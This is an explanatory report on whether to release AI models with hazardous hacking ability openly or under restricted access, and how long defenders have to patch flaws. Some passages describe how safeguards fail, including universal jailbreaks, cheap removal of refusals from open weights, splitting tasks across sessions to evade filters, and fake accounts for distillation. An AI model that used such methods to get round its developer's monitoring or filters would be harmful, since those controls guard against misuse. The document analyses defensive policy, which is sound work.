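# Open or closed release of AI models with hazardous capabilities, and the time it leaves for patching

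## The release decision and the patching window

A company that trains an AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish it as a file that anyone can download. For most models this is a commercial choice. It is also a safety choice when the model has a hazardous capability, meaning it could help a user cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a dangerous pathogen.

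On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is very good at finding security flaws in software and writing attacks that use them. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan for selected organisations to use the model to search for flaws in the systems they depend on. These were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars of free usage. It expected other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safe deployment, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the most important software repaired before then.

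Much of the evidence for the danger came from Anthropic's own tests. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Mythos Preview build attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to build an attack overnight and had a working one the next morning. This skill at building attacks worried the testers most, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

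The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. He still thought the caution was warranted, partly because volunteers who maintain Linux and other open-source software were already receiving a stream of good AI-written flaw reports. Separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, support the claim that the model is a step up from earlier ones.

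Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing flaws. Releasing such a model therefore equips attackers and defenders at the same time.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is a working method of using it. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in its review of the Mythos evidence that finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

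One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found shows all three. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. For 27 years OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This missing check was the vulnerability. The exploit was a message with a start value about two billion away from the real one, which made the arithmetic overflow and crashed the machine. The patch, which Willison traced in OpenBSD's public code, added a condition that ignores any range starting too early. OpenBSD published it on 25 March 2026, but a machine stays open to the attack until its owner installs the fix. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed.

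Security researchers call a flaw that the software's developers do not know about a *zero-day*, and one that is public but not yet widely patched an *N-day*. To avoid making a flaw public too soon, they practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after an agreed time. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described the usual convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. The company will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch appears, so that users can install it.

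### From internal use to open weights

A developer can publish or withhold a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking anyone. Under *closed access*, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls and users send requests through an interface, so the developer can refuse requests, monitor users and ban them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed systems to fully open ones that include the training data. For a hazardous capability, five forms of release matter most.

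| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer | DeepMind's Gopher, when DeepMind announced it |
| Vetted users | Selected outsiders | The developer | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Public interface | Anyone who accepts the terms | The developer | ChatGPT |
| Delayed weights | A limited group first, then anyone | Anyone, after the delay | GPT-2, 2019 |
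| Immediate weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | BLOOM, 2022 |

Developers change how open a release is over time. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of vetted access that security teams could apply for. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already proposed a form of vetted access, in which developers would convene a "rapid response force" of mature organisations with an outsized role in cybersecurity, which would use AI to find flaws in software before its release.

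An early example of delaying the release of a model's weights is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Its developer, OpenAI, feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest of four versions in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the largest after a nine-month delay. In the meantime, four research institutions studied the risks, including a group at Cornell that looked at how easily generated text misleads readers. Before OpenAI released the largest version, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but little sign of anyone able to carry it out, though it conceded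 that it would struggle to see what states were doing. By the last stage, it accepted that withholding the model could not stop a motivated group from replicating it.

It is hard to tell what the nine-month delay achieved. OpenAI hoped the public would learn to be a little more skeptical of what it read, but nobody can measure how much that happened. Software flaws are easier to count, which is one reason the 2026 case is a better test of whether delay helps.

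A delay can also end without the developer's consent. Solaiman notes that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through an interface, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

### The patching window

Defenders with early access have a head start until attackers can get something as good. Let $L$ be the time until a comparable model is available without enforceable safeguards, counted from the day defenders first get access. Typically the window closes when another developer publishes the weights of such a model. Let $R$ be the time, from the same day, that it takes to find a given flaw, verify it, write a fix and get the fix installed. Defenders close the flaw in time if $R < L$. Over many flaws:

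$$\text{share closed in time} = \frac{\text{number of flaws with } R < L}{\text{number of flaws}}$$

If four flaws have $R$ of 20, 60, 100 and 300 days, half of them are repaired within a 90-day window and three quarters within a 120-day window. Extending the window from 120 to 250 days adds nothing, because no repair finishes in that time. Extra delay helps only to the extent that more repairs finish during it. Defenders can also raise the share repaired without extra delay, by hiring more people to check reports or by making updates install faster.

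The formula gives every flaw equal weight, whether it is in a browser on a billion machines or in a tool that hardly anyone runs. A flaw that defenders never find has no finite $R$ and stays open however long the window lasts. Installation is also gradual. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models it with a share of protected machines that rises steadily after the patch ships, while the damage from an attack shrinks in proportion. Giving a flaw a single $R$ therefore requires a cut-off, such as the day 90 percent of machines have the fix.

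$R$ can be long when measured from that starting day. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws it had disclosed. $R$ also depends on who has access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that US firms with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

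Landolt and colleagues argue that releasing an AI model to everyone at once favors attackers, because defenders have more steps to complete. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. If both get the same AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. In their game-theoretic model, the defender benefits from a gap between the two sides' AI models, and the best option is a timed release to defenders first. They assumed that defenders have more steps and took their estimates of AI ability from a panel of language models, so the result is better treated as a statement of the argument than as a measurement.

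Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that $L$ differs between attackers. A state agency may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or use *distillation*, training its own model on the outputs of the stronger one. A petty criminal waits for a free download, and small defenders often lack the state agency's options too. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage over the people it should protect. Commey's baseline assumes that the attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and the defenders 1.43. Release would not necessarily be better, because publishing the weights gives nearly the whole capability to opportunists who had no other way to get it.

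Commey also puts chance into the comparison of $R$ and $L$. Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights after a time $\tau$. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a random time, at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, and sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of $\lambda_S$ per year. If the two times are independent and each rate stays constant, the chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

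$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With Commey's baseline of $\lambda_S = 0.95$ and a half-year window, defenders who need three months on average succeed 74 percent of the time, and those who need a year succeed 32 percent of the time. An unlimited window would raise the slower group's figure only to 51 percent, because the developer controls the window length $\tau$ but has much less influence over $\lambda_S$.

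### Where the idea comes from

Coordinated disclosure already relied on similar reasoning. Landolt and colleagues trace it to an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to patch the flaw but short enough to make the vendor hurry. Coordinated disclosure works as long as attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before others find it independently, and most machines are updated before attackers can turn the published patch into an exploit. AI agents make all of these conditions less likely to hold, because anyone with a good enough model can search for the same flaw cheaply. Early access to the model is meant to give defenders back their head start.

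In AI policy, the proposal to withhold weights systematically came from Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Developers would stop releasing their systems openly and instead give people controlled access. For this to work, a developer must restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while leaving safe uses available.

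Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that such control weakens with time because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Once a capability has spread, they argued, society can still make harmful use harder, block the initial harm, or limit the damage afterwards. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company could hide its staff's contact details, train staff to spot the messages, and plant false documents for intruders to find. To keep up, a society has to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. They recommended staged release because it leaves more time for this work. They also noted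 that the frontier's lead over widely available systems could let defenders fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the interval between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She was opposing a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by controlling chips, weights and safeguards. In her view, a government can track the few largest training runs but cannot indefinitely contain a fixed level of ability, because reproducing it gets cheaper each year. She argued that trying to contain it would mean monitoring more and more people, with less and less effect.

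According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Her buffer can therefore start before the model exists, as soon as the forecast is clear, whereas $L$ starts when defenders get access. Much of the useful work, such as training power grid operators or planning for recovery, doesn't require access to the new model and could begin in that earlier period. She did not promise that the time would be enough. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, closing the window without any new release.

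## What a developer can control before and after publishing weights

The patching window closes when a comparable model becomes available without enforceable safeguards. Whether a developer can enforce a safeguard depends mostly on where the safeguard runs. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them. Identity checks, filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

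Much of a model's protection can sit outside its weights. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, went to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned a version for life scientists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, publishing Fable's weights would also publish those of Mythos.

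The table lists the controls roughly in the order in which a request meets them.

| Control | Under closed access | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access tiers | Determine who may use the model, and with which safeguards | Gone, because anyone can download a copy |
| Input and output filters | Block or reroute dangerous requests and answers | Optional for whoever runs the copy |
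| Trained refusals | Make the model itself decline | Still in the weights, but removable |
| Monitoring across sessions | Reveals patterns that single requests hide | Gone, because the developer sees no traffic |
| Account bans | Cut off a user caught misusing the model | Gone, because a copy needs no account |
| Repairs to safeguards | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose the new version |
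| Withdrawal | Stops all use | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

### Identity checks and access tiers

OpenAI has described its access tiers in the most detail. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, set out three. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for jobs such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

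OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the public version declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for running it against a live website and tested the tool on a local test service.

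In August OpenAI replaced this scheme with two tiers for approved defenders, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives them the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen the public's security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer requests and has further training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits. Applicants verify their identity, accept limits on how they use the model and sign legal statements. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, which makes it harder to take over a vetted account with a stolen password.

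None of this works for published weights, because the checks protect an account and a downloaded file works without one. A developer could still verify people's identities before letting them download the weights. Meta tried something similar with Llama, but the weights leaked.

### Filters

The filters on Fable are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for signs of misuse. When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

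Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. The classifiers should always block work such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which helps attackers far more than defenders. They also block exploit development and penetration testing, even though security professionals do both every day, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. Searching for flaws that other models can already find is less risky, and the classifiers let many such requests through. Debugging and installing patches should pass freely.

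The boundaries between these groups are blurry, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Even so, the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company later narrowed the margin. The new version is allowed to search for vulnerabilities but not to build exploits for them, and users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the security classifiers.

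Anthropic could make that change without retraining Fable, because a classifier is a separate program. The same separation makes filters useless against a determined attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can run the model without a filter. A developer can still publish a filter alongside an open model, and a company that builds a product on the model may find it useful. The French company Mistral released a small open filter of this kind in 2026.

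### Trained refusals

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so unlike a filter, it remains after publication. With the security filters lifted, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models did.

OpenAI's figures suggest how much trained refusals can limit a model. It tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the public safeguards on and 2.0 percent on Daybreak Blue, where the filters are off, so the model's trained refusals stopped nearly all of these requests even without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained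 about its refusals.

The jump from 2 to 95 percent came from further training, and anyone with a model's weights can train it further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for people who have the weights. Summarising a study by Anthropic, Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the price of removing the safeguards from the open model GLM-5.3 at about 1,200 dollars. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data or try to make the weights resist tampering, and these measures too stay with the model after release.

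### Monitoring and bans

A filter checks one conversation at a time, but an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over many sessions or accounts. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to catch this. Business customers objected on privacy grounds, and for Fable 5.1 the company announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

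Monitoring also helps against distillation. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Fake accounts also weaken bans, because a banned user can come back under another name unless the developer checks identities. Bans are therefore less effective when a company sells anonymous access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can monitor and ban only the customers of its own hosted service, because it doesn't receive the requests of people who run copies on their own machines. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, told reporters that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added request screening and monitoring. According to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters, critics replied that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

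### Repairs and withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

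Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

The danger may have been small. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including Opus 4.8, they found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The interruption left customers without Fable for 19 days, and defenders without Mythos 5 until the government let a set of US organisations use it again on 26 June. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. Still, the episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide within a day and change its safeguards before bringing it back.

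Lambert (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai began offering its model GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, the day after Fable became unavailable. Z.ai published the weights three days later. If someone had then found a serious problem with GLM-5.2, Z.ai could have shut down its own service and posted a safer version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

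### How well safeguards on open models work

In July 2026 AISI published tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but the testers easily got past these refusals.

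The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the security test on it. These results are second-hand, from The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which took them from TechCrunch.

GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, however. It refused most of the 30 requests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Well-known bypass techniques did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious framing, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The refusals seem to depend heavily on what users say about their intentions, which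 would help explain why SaferAI found none. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the trained refusals intact. It notes that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, since an attacker could remove the refusals first.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so I would put more weight on the AISI and CAISI results.

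Open and closed models differ partly in how much effort their developers put into safety. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and it could probably have trained the model to refuse more. More refusals would deter casual users, who may be numerous, but would do little against anyone willing to spend some money on removing them.

### How closed models fail

Enforceable safeguards can still be weak. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets a model to comply with a whole class of forbidden requests. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious security request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was.

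Other closed models have done no better. Testers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that, across the industry, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

The best safeguards are improving, though. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the one with stronger safeguards. It has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside researchers who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks that completely preventing universal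 jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch an attacker before the technique spreads.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it rates 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when the flaw was new, this would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate 0. By the same logic, the safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an open model can do the same things.

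#### Stolen weights and misused access

An attacker who steals a closed model's weights gets everything that publication would have given, including the ability to train out refusals instead of relying on a jailbreak. The developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw the stolen copy. Theft does less damage than publication if the thief keeps the copy private, as a state agency might well do, because other users are still subject to the safeguards. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can download them, as with an open release.

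Theft is a particular problem for models like Mythos, because the ability that leads developers to restrict a model also makes it worth stealing. Fable, the public model, runs on the same weights as Mythos, so Anthropic has to guard Fable's weights just as carefully, however strict Fable's filters are.

Intruders can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. The trade site VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly reaching Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI within days of its launch. Such access is less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can cut it off once it notices.

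Vetted users could also misuse the model, as when an engineer employed in security attacks a target without authorisation. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse. Its contracts and monitoring may deter such a user or expose one afterwards, but a model that completes 95 percent of advanced attack requests will itself block few of them. Each new group of vetted users gives more defenders access, but also makes it more likely that the developer will approve someone who misuses the model.

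### Safeguards that can fail and safeguards that nobody can enforce

When someone breaks a closed model's safeguards, the developer may be able to limit how long the break lasts. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak on average 60 days after each repair, and the developer takes 10 days to notice it and fix the filter. The attackers can then bypass the safeguards for 10 days out of every 70, or one-seventh of the time. With open weights, a single success is permanent. Someone who has removed the model's refusals can also post the altered version, which others can then use without knowing how to remove the refusals themselves.

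The closed model's advantage depends on the developer noticing jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a group keeps secret and uses sparingly might work for months. Even after the developer fixes the filter, any exploit an attacker has already built with the model will work until the software it targets is patched.

Commey's point that $L$ differs between attackers therefore applies to jailbreaks too. Most criminals could not have jailbroken GPT-5.5 as AISI's experts did in six hours, so the model's safeguards were a real obstacle to them. A group as skilled as AISI's testers could have used most of the model's abilities soon after its launch, until OpenAI discovered the jailbreak and repaired the filters. Once a comparable model's weights are open, less skilled attackers have those abilities too, and the developer can't remove them with a later repair.

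## How long other developers take to catch up, and why

Researchers estimate how long the patching window lasts by measuring the *capability lag*, the time between one model reaching a level of ability and another model reaching it. For hacking, most estimates from 2026 put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. For general ability, the estimates range from about two to six months.

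### Measuring a lag

Researchers take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates. If the open model came out at time $t_o$ with score $s$, and each closed model came out at time $t_c$ with score $s_c$, then

$$\text{lag} = t_o - \min\{\,t_c : s_c \ge s\,\}$$

In July 2026, for example, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per attempt. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest eight required ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days.

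AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which makes the lag 204 days, or just under seven months.

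These two results are the ends of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the results from its cyber ranges less than those from the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model that stalls on a range may also be unable to follow a long plan, rather than lack the hacking skill for the next step.

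CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and compared it with closed models both on security tasks alone and on its whole set of tests. The table uses Epoch AI's release dates for the closed models.

| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Its release date | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days |
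| CAISI, security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| CAISI, all tasks | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |

The estimate of four to seven months applies to the best open model AISI tested. The other open model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest closed models even when new. Only the best open model matters for the patching window, since attackers can choose which one to download.

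### Kimi K3 and the gap in building exploits

Some results can't easily be expressed as a lag in months. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own interface and promised the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model before the weights came out, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

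Their main test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told about each flaw and has to turn it into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to reading and writing its memory and finally running code of the attacker's choosing. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent.

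The gap was widest at the last stage. Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

How far Kimi K3 lagged behind the best closed models depends on the standard. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before Mythos Preview did in April. If one completion is enough, open models were due to catch up by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 had not caught up in reliability, since the two best closed models completed the network in six and seven of their ten attempts. It had not caught up on full exploits either.

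The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone who can run the model many times unnoticed needs about ten attempts to succeed at Kimi K3's success rate, and between one and two at the best closed model's. If runs are cheap, that difference matters little. But an attacker who sets off alarms with every failed attempt may be stopped before making ten.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US developers' filters for the comparison, so the gap reflects ability rather than refusals. They called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

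### Indexes that combine many tests

A single benchmark can overstate the ability of a model that happens to suit it, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months and 7 points. Open models therefore fell slightly further behind in general ability over roughly the period in which AISI saw them narrow the gap in hacking.

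Individual scores on this index are quite uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the low end, GPT-5 was ahead of Kimi K2.6 more than eight months before its release. A score at the high end would put Kimi K2.6 above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The errors in different models' scores probably overlap, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but still uncertain by months. Averaging over several models, as Epoch AI does, reduces the uncertainty.

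Epoch AI also has a version of the index for cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open model on it was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 with 162 and Mythos Preview with 165. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, derives a lag of six to seven months from this comparison. The strongest closed models that October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

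The figure of six to seven months is counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for some weeks. AISI counts from one release date to the other, which gives a shorter lag for the same two models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both measures for a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about level with Claude Fable 5.1. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Fable 5.1 had been out for 64 days. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

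Moonshot had already offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October. The lag to that date was only 52 days, but the patching window doesn't close until the weights are released.

Raschka applied the same method to earlier open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best public closed models when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These lags show no clear trend. They are also shorter than the lags for hacking, partly because Raschka compared open models only with closed models that the public could use. This excludes restricted models such as Mythos Preview, the kind for which the lag matters most.

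Different indices from the same testing firm can also give different answers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

### The December 2026 comparison

In July AISI had warned that its estimate might not hold for the next generation of models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and it was unclear whether open developers could repeat them as quickly.

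AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed comparably. AISI ran both on three new networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside the network. The second is an advanced version of Doing Life in which the model starts outside, with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. The third, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

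| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own interface four and a half months after that date, and released the weights just under five months after it. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while open models had become better at hacking.

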